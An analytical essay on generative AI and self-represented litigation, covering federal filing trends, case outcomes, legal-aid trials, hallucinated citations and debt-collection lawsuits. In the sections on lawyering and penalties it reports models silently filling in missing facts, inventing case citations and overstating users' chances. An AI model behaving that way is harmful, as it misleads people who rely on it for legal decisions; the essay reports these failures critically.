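Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of Shah and Levy, rejects AI detectors as a research method. It points out that the benchmark they cite for Pangram contained no legal text, and that detectors tend to flag people who write English as a second language, who may be common among the self-represented. Shah and Levy's 800 older complaints answer the first objection, because a detector that wrongly flags one complaint in 800 can't produce a figure of 18% by mistake. They are weaker evidence about second-language writers, since most of the sample probably came from lawyers. The critique wrongly treats all 1,600 complaints as the work of self-represented people. It also calls them the data at the centre of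 the paper, but the evidence that filings grew comes from court records and doesn't depend on a detector.

### Whether something else caused the rise

Georgetown Law mainly objects that financial hardship could explain the increase. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay a $2,000 credit card bill can't pay a lawyer either. Filings had also been climbing since 2021, before ChatGPT was released, according to the critique.

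The case-level records in the table above do show a rise before ChatGPT, from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022, but that only brought the share back to its level before the pandemic. The debt explanation would also predict more self-represented defendants, since people who fall behind on loans get sued, but the number of those defendants fell.

Federal courts can waive the filing fee for people who are short of money. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Because total filings grew, cases with a waiver still rose by roughly 30%, while cases without one rose by roughly 70%. Some of the new plaintiffs are plainly not poor. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a software engineering manager at Google who drafted lawsuits with his son calls AI "a game changer" for people like him, who speak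 English as a second language and have no legal training.

The critique's best evidence for an economic cause comes from the financial crisis and its aftermath. By its reading of Shah and Levy's data, self-represented filings grew 42% between 2008 and 2012, and their share rose from 10% to 14%. Shah and Levy describe the share in those years as stable, and cite an earlier study that found the same. If Georgetown Law is right, a severe recession can raise the share by four percentage points in four years. The recent rise was about five points in two years, without a comparable recession. Hardship may still have contributed, since people who lose a job or a house sometimes sue over it.

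Politics is a more plausible explanation for the last part of the rise. The critique notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or cut back 42 enforcement actions by October 2025, and that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new cases. When agencies stop suing on people's behalf, more people may sue for themselves, and civil rights is one of the areas where self-representation grew most. The number of filings had its largest yearly increase, about 10,000, in fiscal 2025, but the share had already risen by three points in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration. Immigration policy could also have had an effect, because Shah and Levy's simple group includes petitions by detained immigrants, whose number depends on how many people the government detains.

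A before-and-after series can show when filings departed from their earlier pattern and in which kinds of case, but not what would have happened without ChatGPT. Everyone got access at the same time, so there are no courts without AI to compare with, and Shah and Levy say they don't claim to have identified a causal effect. Comparisons within the series help, because a rival explanation must also account for why plaintiffs increased and defendants did not, why fee-payers increased more than people with fee waivers, and why freely written complaints changed more than forms.

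Cohen-Sasson also reports a correlation of 0.94 between the quarterly share of flagged complaints and the number of people using ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence because anything that rose steadily over the same eleven quarters would correlate about as well. The odds that a plaintiff is self-represented rose by about 60% without controls for district and type of case, and by 36% with them. Part of the rise therefore reflects a shift in filings towards districts and types of case where people often went without lawyers, although newcomers using AI may have caused some of that shift.

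AI is probably the largest cause of the growth since 2024, but nobody has measured its share. It is a less likely cause of the growth in 2023, when Shah and Levy's detector found AI text in only 1% of complaints. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases in state courts also rose, from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes, which include many suits by debt collectors. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts said that administrators don't know whether AI caused the increase.

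### Dismissals, wins and settlements

The outcomes of these cases are a test of the two views of friction, that it keeps out weak claims or that it keeps out people who are poor, ill or busy. In Cohen-Sasson's data, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged free-form complaints whose cases had ended, against 53.6% of the unflagged ones, which might suggest that the flagged claims were weaker. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won three of the 47 judgments in their cases (6.4%), against 8.4% for the others, but three wins are too few to show much about AI's effect on winning.

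The dismissal gap may also exaggerate how much worse the flagged complaints did. Only 12% of the flagged cases that had ended reached a judgment, against 17% of the others, and defendants won nearly all of those judgments. If no case appears in both counts, adding judgments for defendants to dismissals gives a failure rate of about 72% for flagged complaints and 70% for the rest. Much of the dismissal gap would then come from flagged cases failing sooner. Nearly half of them ended before the defendant had formally answered, which saves both sides some expense.

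Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, before and after the arrival of AI:

| How the case ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Judgment against the self-represented party | 19% | 13% |
| Judgment for the self-represented party | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of cases has not detectably changed. Cohen-Sasson's dismissal gap is compatible with this. Shah and Levy compare periods and can't tell who used AI, while Cohen-Sasson compares flagged and unflagged complaints within the later period. If one complaint in six is flagged and judges dismiss those 7.5 points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by little more than one point. Movements of three points for other reasons could easily hide that rise. In both studies, defeats also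 shift from judgments to dismissals.

Neither view of friction fits these results well. The new claims seem to do about as well as the old ones, which counts against the idea that hassle mainly screened out bad cases. But the falling share of fee waivers suggests that the newcomers are not mostly the poorest people. Many may have been able to afford the $405 fee but not a lawyer.

If AI has helped people without lawyers, the gain is in settlements. They reached about 390 settlements a quarter within 180 days before AI, and over 900 by mid-2025. About 4,000 cases ended in that time, so a win rate under 1% means fewer than about 40 wins. A study that counted only wins would miss most of the people who got something from their lawsuits.

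More settlements can lower the win rate even when plaintiffs do better. Suppose 100 people sue, 10 of them have strong claims, and the other 90 lose in court. If five of the 10 settle and five win in court, the win rate among the 95 judgments is 5.3%. If better drafting makes the strength of their claims obvious and nine settle, only one of the 91 judgments is a win, and the rate falls to 1.1%. All 10 still get paid, most of them without waiting for a judgment.

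The court records don't show whether this happened. They don't include settlement amounts, so a settlement may be a full repayment or a few hundred dollars paid to end the case. The 180-day limit also excludes slower cases, including many that both sides take seriously.

### What the extra cases cost courts and defendants

Before AI, self-represented cases averaged 16.9 docket entries in their first 180 days. By mid-2025 they averaged 23.3, a rise of 38%. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides rose 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5. The counts don't show whether the parties or the judge account for the rise. Almost all of the rise in self-represented cases was in the simple group, where entries per case rose 48%. Entries per case hardly changed in the complex group. Cases took no longer to finish.

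Shah and Levy describe the additional cases as a burden on the courts, and Georgetown Law objects that this blames people for using the only help they can afford. Shah and Levy's own figures give the objection some support. Federal courts received about 31,000 more civil cases in fiscal 2025 than in an average year before AI, and lawyers filed about 41% of the additional cases. A self-represented case now produces almost the same number of docket entries as any other. But the number of judges is nearly fixed, and judges have to do more for people without lawyers, such as reading their complaints generously and checking them for basic defects. Docket entries from self-represented cases in an average court also rose by 158%, which increased the courts' work regardless of who is to blame.

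Defendants mostly pay for lawyers' time. If a company's lawyers have to read or answer three of the six extra entries, at two hours each and $400 an hour, the company pays $2,400 more for a case it would probably have won anyway. Shah and Levy expect the federal government to have particular trouble, since an agency can't hire lawyers as fast as people can file. They name civil rights, immigration and benefit appeals as the areas of largest growth. But Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share fell in immigration and Social Security cases, so the pressure on agencies may come mainly from civil rights suits.

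Higher defence costs could also explain the rise in settlements, even if the claims are no stronger, because a company will pay more to end a case that costs more to fight. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise companies to assess every such suit early and consistently, to control costs while responding fairly. A company that does this well would settle strong claims sooner and stop paying for weak ones. If many companies follow the advice, the settlement share will become a better measure of the quality of claims.

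## How much AI help improves an individual's case

The federal court records can't show whether AI made anyone's case stronger. A randomised trial could, because assigning help by chance makes the two groups alike on average in other respects. There seems to be no finished trial that gave people AI help and followed their real cases to the end. Stanford University (2026) reports that its researchers are running a trial, but it tests a redesigned eviction notice, not a chatbot. Trials with human lawyers exist and offer a benchmark.

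### What lawyers add

Legal aid offices usually have more applicants than they can represent, and some in Massachusetts let researchers choose at random who was offered full representation. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) covered disputes over unemployment benefits, in which supervised Harvard law students represented the claimants. Two randomised trials on evictions followed. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) covered cases mostly heard in a specialised Housing Court, and *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) covered cases in an ordinary District Court.

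| Trial | Cases | Help for the comparison group | Result with an offer of full representation | Result for the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | 207 | Contact details for other legal services | 76% won | 72% won |
| Eviction, Housing Court | 184 | Advice, help with forms, and a lawyer for settlement talks on the day | 33% kept their homes | 34% kept their homes |
| Eviction, District Court | 129 | Help with forms | About two-thirds kept their homes | About one-third kept their homes |

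Only the District Court trial found a clear benefit, and it was large. Tenants in its treatment group also received payments or rent waivers worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, against 1.9 months for the comparison group. In the Housing Court trial, tenants with full representation got about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time and the others about 1.7 hours, but there was no detectable difference in who kept the home or how much rent they saved. The Housing Court trial was too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

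In slides comparing the lawyers in the two eviction trials, Greiner and colleagues describe those in District Court as aggressive and confrontational and those in Housing Court as deal-brokers. The District Court office also sought out tenants individually and screened them, while the Housing Court office waited for people to call. Nearly every Housing Court case went through a forceful "mediation" run by a court employee, and only seven of 137 lawsuits had a hearing with evidence, so lawyers there may have had little opportunity to make use of their extra ten hours.

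A 1972 experiment supports the same conclusion. Stapleton and Teitelbaum gave lawyers to young people accused of delinquency in two American courts. In one court, the share found delinquent fell from 56% to 40%. In the other, where proceedings were informal and the judge dominated, lawyers made no discernible difference.

Another possible explanation for the unemployment trial's result is that the hearings were simple enough, or the judges helpful enough, for claimants to manage alone. The people who phoned the Harvard office may also have been unusually capable. The one clear effect of an offer of help was to delay the decision by about two weeks. Roughly a third of the claimants had lost benefits through an official's mistake that the hearing would correct, so the delay probably made many of them wait longer for money they were owed. AI help needn't cause this delay, since a model can read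 a case file the day it arrives.

In both eviction trials, the comparison group had help with the answer, which is the tenant's formal reply to the lawsuit, and with forms asking the landlord for information. A chatbot offers similar help. About two-thirds of the District Court tenants who had only that help still lost their homes, and a lawyer who fought the case doubled the share who stayed. In the contest model, raising a tenant's chance of staying from one-third to two-thirds requires the tenant's legal work to become four times as effective relative to the landlord's. The trials don't compare help with forms to no help at all, though, which is the relevant comparison for many people.

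People also have to use the help. In the Housing Court, 44% of the comparison tenants whose cases reached court did not use the free lawyer, although all had contacted the office and attended a meeting. A chatbot is easier to reach because people can use it at home instead of going to a desk in a courthouse.

### From the first notice to the hearing

A tenant who finds a three-day eviction notice on her door first has to recognise that she may have a defence. A chatbot can explain the notice and list common defences in plain language, but its answer depends on what she tells it. In many American states, a landlord who accepts part of the rent after serving a notice may lose the right to rely on that notice. If she doesn't mention such a payment and the chatbot doesn't prompt her for it, she may never learn that it matters.

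Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that tests of legal AI miss the difficulty of working from a layperson's account, because lawyers write the questions, putting the relevant facts in a sensible order and leaving out irrelevant ones. These tests measure a model's best performance, but a tenant's result depends on how well the model handles a long, upset and incomplete account. When Lou and Shin rewrote multiple-choice questions from a law exam to resemble the accounts that people without lawyers give, three models did worse on them. They also cite a study in which models filled in missing facts with their own assumptions, without saying so, 41% of the time. Most of their evidence about models comes from 2023 to 2025, and newer models are much stronger, but even a stronger model needs to find out the relevant facts.

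The tenant then has to choose whether to fight the eviction, ask for time to move, apply for rent relief or complain to a housing inspector. A model can set out these options, but the choice depends on her finances, how badly she wants to stay, and the local court's usual practice. A bad choice can do more damage than a clumsy letter. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over a woman who, it alleges, followed ChatGPT's advice to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. OpenAI told NPR that the complaint has no merit (Kaste, 2026, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*).

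Models help most with drafting. Lou and Shin describe an experiment in which lay people and trained lawyers wrote claims from the same facts, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay claims lower overall. The lay writers reported legally relevant details less effectively and sometimes confused the reader. A model quickly fixes many of these problems. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), a defence lawyer says that self-represented opponents were answering her filings within an hour.

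That speed makes it easier to meet deadlines, which matter most to defendants, who can lose by default if they miss one. But the deadline depends on how and when the landlord delivered the papers, and on local rules that a model may get wrong. Stanford Law School wants to test AI on eviction clinic tasks such as finding defects in a three-day notice, preparing the tenant's answer, and asking the court to reopen a case that the tenant lost by default.

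Gathering evidence is harder to delegate to AI. A model can turn a folder of messages and photographs into a dated list and identify gaps, but it can't inspect the boiler or persuade a neighbour to testify. The Housing Court lawyers spent some of their time requesting inspections, which a tenant can also do on a model's advice.

Much of the negotiating in that court happened in a corridor. A volunteer lawyer would talk to the tenant for 10 to 25 minutes before a mediation session of 20 to 30 minutes. A model can help a tenant work out beforehand what she owes and the worst deal she would accept, which puts her in a better position. Once talks start, she has to judge whether the landlord is bluffing and whether the mediator's prediction of how the judge would rule is right. Chatbots tend to overstate people's chances, which could lead her to refuse a good offer.

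AI can help someone rehearse for a hearing, but they usually have to answer the judge's questions without it. In 2023, the American company DoNotPay planned to have a defendant in traffic court repeat what an AI told them through an earpiece, but dropped the idea after its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

AI might also help defendants who never turn up in court. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether the party suing has met the legal requirements for winning by default, and quotes the documents that support each conclusion. In a test with 66 law students acting as court reviewers, the tool cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on requirements that involved a lot of searching. Defendants would need no skill to benefit if the court used the tool.

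### Experiments with AI help

The best-controlled experiments on AI and legal work have used law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 60 students completed realistic tasks, such as drafting a complaint and a contract, with or without GPT-4, and graders did not know who had used it. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, but it cut the time taken by 12% to 32%, depending on the task.

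*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 127 students and six assignments. Some students used o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and others used Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves real sources. Both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments. On the tasks with statistically significant gains in productivity, a measure combining quality and speed, it rose by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. Students using o1-preview also introduced some invented material, while those using Vincent introduced about as much as students without AI.

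AI help therefore went from barely improving quality to clearly improving it within about two years of model development. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than either GPT-4 or o1-preview, so these trials probably understate what current tools can do on the same tasks. Longer assignments remain difficult. Zhang and colleagues report an October 2026 test of multi-step legal work in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. They work for a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, but an outside evaluator ran this test. A brief that falls short of a full pass can still be far better than what a tenant would write alone.

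Field evidence from legal aid is more encouraging but weaker. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2024) gave legal aid workers paid AI tools for up to two months, and about 90% of them reported being more productive. A randomly chosen group that also received coaching reported better results than the rest. These are the workers' own estimates, and the study didn't measure whether their clients won more often. Even so, the results suggest that some training makes the tools more useful.

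Experiments with the general public have mostly measured trust. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025), 288 people across three experiments read legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model. Those who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. When asked to, people could tell the two apart better than chance, so they didn't simply mistake the AI for a lawyer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) found that people in Reddit discussions acted on AI advice because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them. A minority checked it by asking several models, and some posted it for others to assess.

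Warnings seem unlikely to greatly reduce people's use of AI for legal help. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), which describes an experiment in which 1,252 users sent 3,847 queries to GPT-4, concludes that warnings may make people more careful but won't stop them from asking, since many can't afford the alternative.

### Beginners and experts

In Choi and colleagues' trial, the weakest law students improved most on the tasks where GPT-4 helped with quality. AI may not narrow the gap between a tenant and her landlord's lawyer in the same way, because even the weakest law student knows what a complaint is for, and the researchers had already chosen the task and supplied the facts.

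*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a trial outside law with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some of them could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, choosing their own questions. Access to the assistant made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. An early version of the paper suggested that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems.

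Someone representing herself is in some ways more like the business owner than the law student, because she decides what to ask and has to judge the answer. Lou and Shin worry that better models will therefore widen the gap, because lawyers can supply better facts and notice mistakes. The Kenyan result makes this worry plausible, but it concerns business profits and a 2023 model, so it doesn't show whether the same would happen in law.

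The two findings are compatible if beginners gain most on well-defined tasks and experts gain most on tasks that someone must first define. Disputing a parking fine or recovering a deposit is closer to the first kind, because only a few arguments are possible and a form often lists the facts needed. An employment dispute with years of emails is closer to the second kind. A person with no lawyer can be better off with AI even if her opponent's lawyer gains more from it, provided the opponent doesn't use the gain to fight her harder.

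### Invented cases and penalties

The best-documented failure of AI legal help is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case that doesn't exist. It became widely known in 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. By late November 2026 he had found 2,334 decisions worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The United States has the most, partly because its court records are easier to search.

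Most of these cases involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026), so a legal education doesn't prevent the mistake. In June 2026, people without lawyers accounted for about 60% of 1,058 American cases and lawyers for about 40% (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Lawyers file most federal lawsuits, so the 60% share suggests that people without lawyers make the mistake, or get caught, more often per case. That comparison is less clear because about a third of the American cases are in state courts, where going without a lawyer is common.

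The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. With 117 by 23 November, the fourth quarter was on course for about 200, although he may still find more. He largely credits better models and tools. Since AI use in court filings rose over the same period, the risk per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the number of cases. He also thinks the total is small, all things considered. The UNC librarian who wrote the June account was less reassured, because the database includes only people who were caught and whose cases a court reported.

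Less visible errors may be replacing invented cases. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Anyone can check for free whether a case exists, but checking that it supports the argument takes a careful reading, and noticing a needless concession takes someone who understands the dispute. The remaining errors are therefore the ones a self-represented person is least able to find.

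Penalties for filings that cite AI-faked cases have grown. In April 2025, a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Later that year, an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500, and in March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700. The large sums often reimburse opponents for the time they spent on the bad filings.

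Courts seem to fine people without lawyers much less often. Strom counted at least 24 such fines in the United States by March 2026, when the database held roughly 800 American cases. If about 60% of those cases involved self-represented people, around one in twenty of them was fined. However, more than half of these fines had come since December. The largest, over $66,000, was against a man who kept filing invented citations after apologising for them. For a one-shotter, a penalty like that could cost far more than losing the original claim.

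### Wins, and a "robot lawyer"

No database tracks how often people win with AI, so individual successes can't show the odds of winning. In May 2026, a woman in London recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business after paying £400 to Garfield AI, a law firm that British regulators have approved to work through AI. Her opponent had a solicitor and a barrister. The blog Live in the Future uses the case to argue that AI legal tools only need to be better than nothing. But a human advocate argued her case in a three-hour trial, so it is better evidence for combining cheap AI preparation with a person in court than for using AI alone.

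NBC News reported in 2025 on a tenant in Long Beach, California, who lost her first trial. She used ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity for her appeal and got the eviction overturned, avoiding about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent. She might also have won with a legal aid lawyer or a good legal guide. People who use AI and lose are also less likely to tell a reporter.

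Companies selling legal AI have an even stronger reason to publicise successes. DoNotPay, the company with the earpiece plan, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check its legal output. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. It paid $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limits and to stop claiming, without evidence, that it could match a professional. The case concerned the company's promises, so the Commission didn't have to show that any customer had lost a dispute because of the software.

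## Mass lawsuits by debt collectors and landlords

When a company sues an American over an unpaid credit card bill, the person usually doesn't respond, so the company wins a default judgment. AI drafting help does nothing for people who never reply, but cheaper legal work can still change how many people a company sues. The contest model predicts that companies will sue over smaller sums as filing gets cheaper, and American debt suits are a large test of that prediction. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs*, plaintiffs filed up to 4.7 million debt suits in 2022.

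### From an old account to a garnished wage

Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, which buy unpaid accounts from banks and other lenders for a fraction of their face value and keep whatever they collect. Encore Capital Group's *2025 Annual Report* describes how Encore, the largest American debt buyer, does this. Before it buys a batch of accounts, it uses statistical models to estimate how much each person will repay, and the total determines its maximum bid. It then writes to people, calls them and offers payment plans, but leaves alone those it believes can't pay. If someone seems able to pay but doesn't reply, a scoring model helps decide whether to send the account to a lawyer. Software has made this process much cheaper than having staff read every account, and debt buyers were using such models long before ChatGPT.

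The next step is the complaint, which for a debt buyer in California must state the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, the date of the last payment and every later owner of the account. The company has most of this in a database and can use it to fill in a template, so a language model helps less here than it helps a tenant who has a long story to put in order. It can help more by finding missing dates in scanned statements and contracts, since a debt buyer's file in Los Angeles averages about 55 pages. AI doesn't reduce the court's filing fee or the cost of delivering the papers.

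Some people who are sued never receive the papers, and others don't recognise the name of the company that bought their debt. Many states require a formal written answer by a tight deadline, sometimes with a fee of hundreds of dollars, before the court will set a hearing date, according to David McClendon of the consulting firm January Advisors, quoted in The Journalist's Resource. The Debt Collection Lab found that fewer than 4% of people sued over debts in Oregon answer.

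Default judgments take very little of the plaintiff's time. In Massachusetts, debt buyers cut the cost of hearings without any AI by hiring stand-ins called coverage attorneys, who may handle as many as 70 cases in a day. GBH News watched one of them ask for $5,822.42 while reading from his phone. He had no printed documents and couldn't give details of the debt. The clerk magistrate told him he should have come prepared, but still granted the judgment.

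A judgment lets the company take money from the person's wages or bank account. The Journalist's Resource cites payroll data from 2014 to 2019 in which creditors typically took about 11% of a worker's gross pay for five months. In 35 states and Washington, D.C., the company can collect on a judgment for at least ten years, so it can wait until the person has a job.

### Why cheaper suits reach smaller debts

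Suppose a company is deciding whether to sue over a $600 debt. It has a 70% chance of getting a judgment and a 50% chance of then collecting on it, so it would recover $600 × 0.7 × 0.5, or $210, on average. If a case costs $250, the company would lose $40 on average by suing, so it doesn't sue. If a case costs $150, it would gain $60, so it does. The price it paid for the debt doesn't affect this decision, because that money is gone either way.

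Choosing better whom to sue has the same effect as cheaper filing. If a scoring model picks people the company has a 65% chance of collecting from, the $600 suit is worth $273 and is profitable even at the old cost. The table shows the smallest debt worth suing over in each case.

| Cost of a case | 50% chance of collecting | 65% chance of collecting |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $714 | $549 |
| $150 | $429 | $330 |

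In this example, cheaper filing lowers the threshold more than better selection does, and together they cut it by more than half. This brings many small debts within reach. In states with data, about half of debt suits have historically been for less than $2,000.

David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who studies these cases, similarly says in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology has made it easier to buy and analyse large batches of accounts. He says "the marginal cost has gone down", so cases with smaller balances can now make a profit. The technology he describes is mostly used to buy and select accounts, and it need not be a language model.

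### How much filing has grown

The National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* gives preliminary figures from about 20 states and territories. In the dozen that break cases down by type, lawsuits by sellers or lenders against customers rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025. Injury and property cases grew only modestly.

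January Advisors found similar growth in court records, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts*. In 2025, debt filings reached 198% of their 2019 level in St. Louis County, Missouri, and 168% in Suffolk County, which includes Boston. In the four states with data on individual plaintiffs, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases as in 2019 and accounted for 23% of all debt filings. Fewer than 4% of the people sued had a lawyer.

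The biggest filers' share of debt suits has also grown. Ten plaintiffs filed 64% of Connecticut's debt suits in 2019 and 80% in 2024, and the top ten's share in Indiana rose from 28% to 47%. This would happen if suing cheaply required an expensive system that only pays for itself over thousands of cases. It would also happen if banks sold more of their bad debts to a few buyers instead of suing the debtors themselves.

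### Whether AI is behind it

The National Center for State Courts suggested in 2025 that AI had contributed to a rise in contract cases, a category that includes debt suits and evictions. These cases rose by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other civil cases did not rise in the same way. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the center, told Law360 that nothing had happened in the economy to explain the increase, and that debt collectors or people without lawyers could be using AI to write complaints.

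The timing counts against this explanation, because the larger of the two increases came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. During the pandemic, stimulus payments helped people pay their bills and lenders postponed collection, and debt suits reached a recent low in 2022. By 2024, filings in Connecticut, North Dakota and Texas were about 20% above their 2019 level and Minnesota's had returned to it, but Wisconsin, Indiana and Virginia were still below it. Much of the growth up to 2024 was therefore a return to pre-pandemic levels, but that can't explain a county where filings have doubled since 2019.

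Growth in unpaid debt explains more of the rise since then. In 2025, banks were writing off credit card balances at close to the highest rate in ten years. Encore spent $682 million on American debt in 2019, $556 million in 2022 and $1,174 million in 2025. Its spending roughly doubled from 2022 to 2025, while suits by sellers and lenders rose about 2.7 times. The comparison is rough, because it sets one company's spending against court filings in a dozen places, and companies sue some time after they buy debt. But it suggests that a larger supply of bad debt could account for much of the increase. Inflation may also contribute by raising balances, which makes more debts large enough to be worth suing over even if the cost of a case stays the same.

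Some companies have also simply decided to sue more. PRA Group (2026), the parent of Portfolio Recovery Associates, credits its higher collections partly to its investments in US legal action. MarketBeat's *PRA Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that its American legal collections grew 28% in 2025, to $483 million. On an early 2026 call transcribed by StatementDog (2026), management said that legal costs had risen by $15 million over the year and welcomed new colleagues who would "help us transform" the company's AI strategy. The company seems to have expanded its lawsuits before making the planned changes to its AI strategy.

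Debt buyers were already driving growth in lawsuits before generative AI existed. A Michigan Supreme Court commission found, according to Law360, that debt cases made up 37% of civil filings in the state's district courts in 2019, and that debt buyers accounted for almost all the recent growth. Electronic filing also cuts the cost of a case by letting firms submit complaints in batches. Nobody seems to have separated its effect from that of language models.

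There is very little direct evidence that these plaintiffs use AI to write their complaints. Robinson told The Journalist's Resource that courts have no real way to track this, but that she would be surprised if law firms weren't using AI for first drafts. She also said that some businesses offer this service. The Stanford figures on AI drafting in Bay Area courts don't cover these cases. Worledge and colleagues wrote in an early draft that filings would "likely" keep rising as debt buyers used AI, then changed this to "may" in the next version. They support this claim by citing Shah and Levy, whose data come from federal courts, while most debt suits are in state courts. AI probably explains little of the rise in filings up to 2023. Its share of the rise since then could be substantial but is unknown.

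### Landlords and other serial filers

In eviction cases, as in debt suits, one side is organised and the other often doesn't respond. According to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), nearly 92% of landlords in Los Angeles County had lawyers in 2023, compared with about 14% of tenants. More than half of tenants filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in default.

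The National Center for State Courts found that landlord-tenant filings rose sharply after the pandemic and have stayed high, but may now be levelling off, while suits by sellers and lenders were still climbing. One possible explanation is that filing costs matter less to landlords than to debt buyers. A landlord whose tenant has stopped paying $1,500 a month loses another $1,500 for each month of delay, so saving $100 on paperwork rarely changes the decision to file. The same saving may well lead a debt buyer to sue over a $600 account. Cheaper filing should therefore add fewer evictions than debt suits. The figures fit this explanation, but they would look the same if AI had affected neither kind of case and the supply of bad debt had grown.

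Companies that sue thousands of people for downloading films can generally claim at least $750 per film under American copyright law. They must pay the $405 federal filing fee, which AI can't lower. No published study seems to have measured whether AI has changed how often they sue.

### Getting more people to answer

A debt buyer's profit on small accounts depends on most people not responding to the suit. Suppose the $600 suit above, at a cost of $150, earns $60 on average when the person doesn't respond. If the person files a decent answer, the company would have to spend another $200 to win perhaps $120, so it does better to drop the case and lose the $150 it has spent. With 6% of people answering, the company still makes about $47 per suit. Once more than about 29% answer, suing over $600 debts loses money, and the company has reason to stop suing anyone over them, including people who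 wouldn't have responded. A tool that helped a quarter of the people sued to respond could therefore protect everyone with a small debt, while one that helped only a few more respond would mostly benefit those few.

Writing the answer is now the easy part of defending a lawsuit. SoloSuit, an American company, sells a tool that helps people prepare one, and general chatbots can do the same. Law360 describes how R. Rex Parris, the mayor of Lancaster, California, used ChatGPT to answer a lawsuit. ChatGPT also offered to write his formal requests for the other side's documents and admissions, and produced them within minutes. Parris has been a trial lawyer for almost 40 years, so he could judge the quality of the results.

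AI can also help people after a default judgment. In July 2025, a federal court in Connecticut agreed to set one aside at the request of a man without a lawyer, although his AI-written filing cited cases that didn't exist. But people must know about a judgment to challenge it, and many first learn of it when money is taken from their pay.

There is no good evidence yet that more people are responding to these lawsuits. Research published in 2023 found that only 6% of people sued by creditors in the Los Angeles court respond, but that research is too early to show an effect of AI. The later figure, that under 4% had a lawyer, doesn't measure how many responded without one. Stanford HAI reports that rules on who may give legal help, and the different computer systems of some 14,000 local court jurisdictions, make it harder for companies to sell AI tools to courts. The Stanford team working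 with the Los Angeles court is trying to reach people earlier. Besides its trial of redesigned eviction notices, it plans to test an AI tool that asks people about their case and refers them to legal help.

### Checking default judgments with AI

A court can protect defendants who don't respond by checking the plaintiff's papers itself. Staff at the Los Angeles court receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, and have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. In 4%, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. If the 4% holds for all 30,000, about 1,200 people a year lose cases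 that the court should have rejected.
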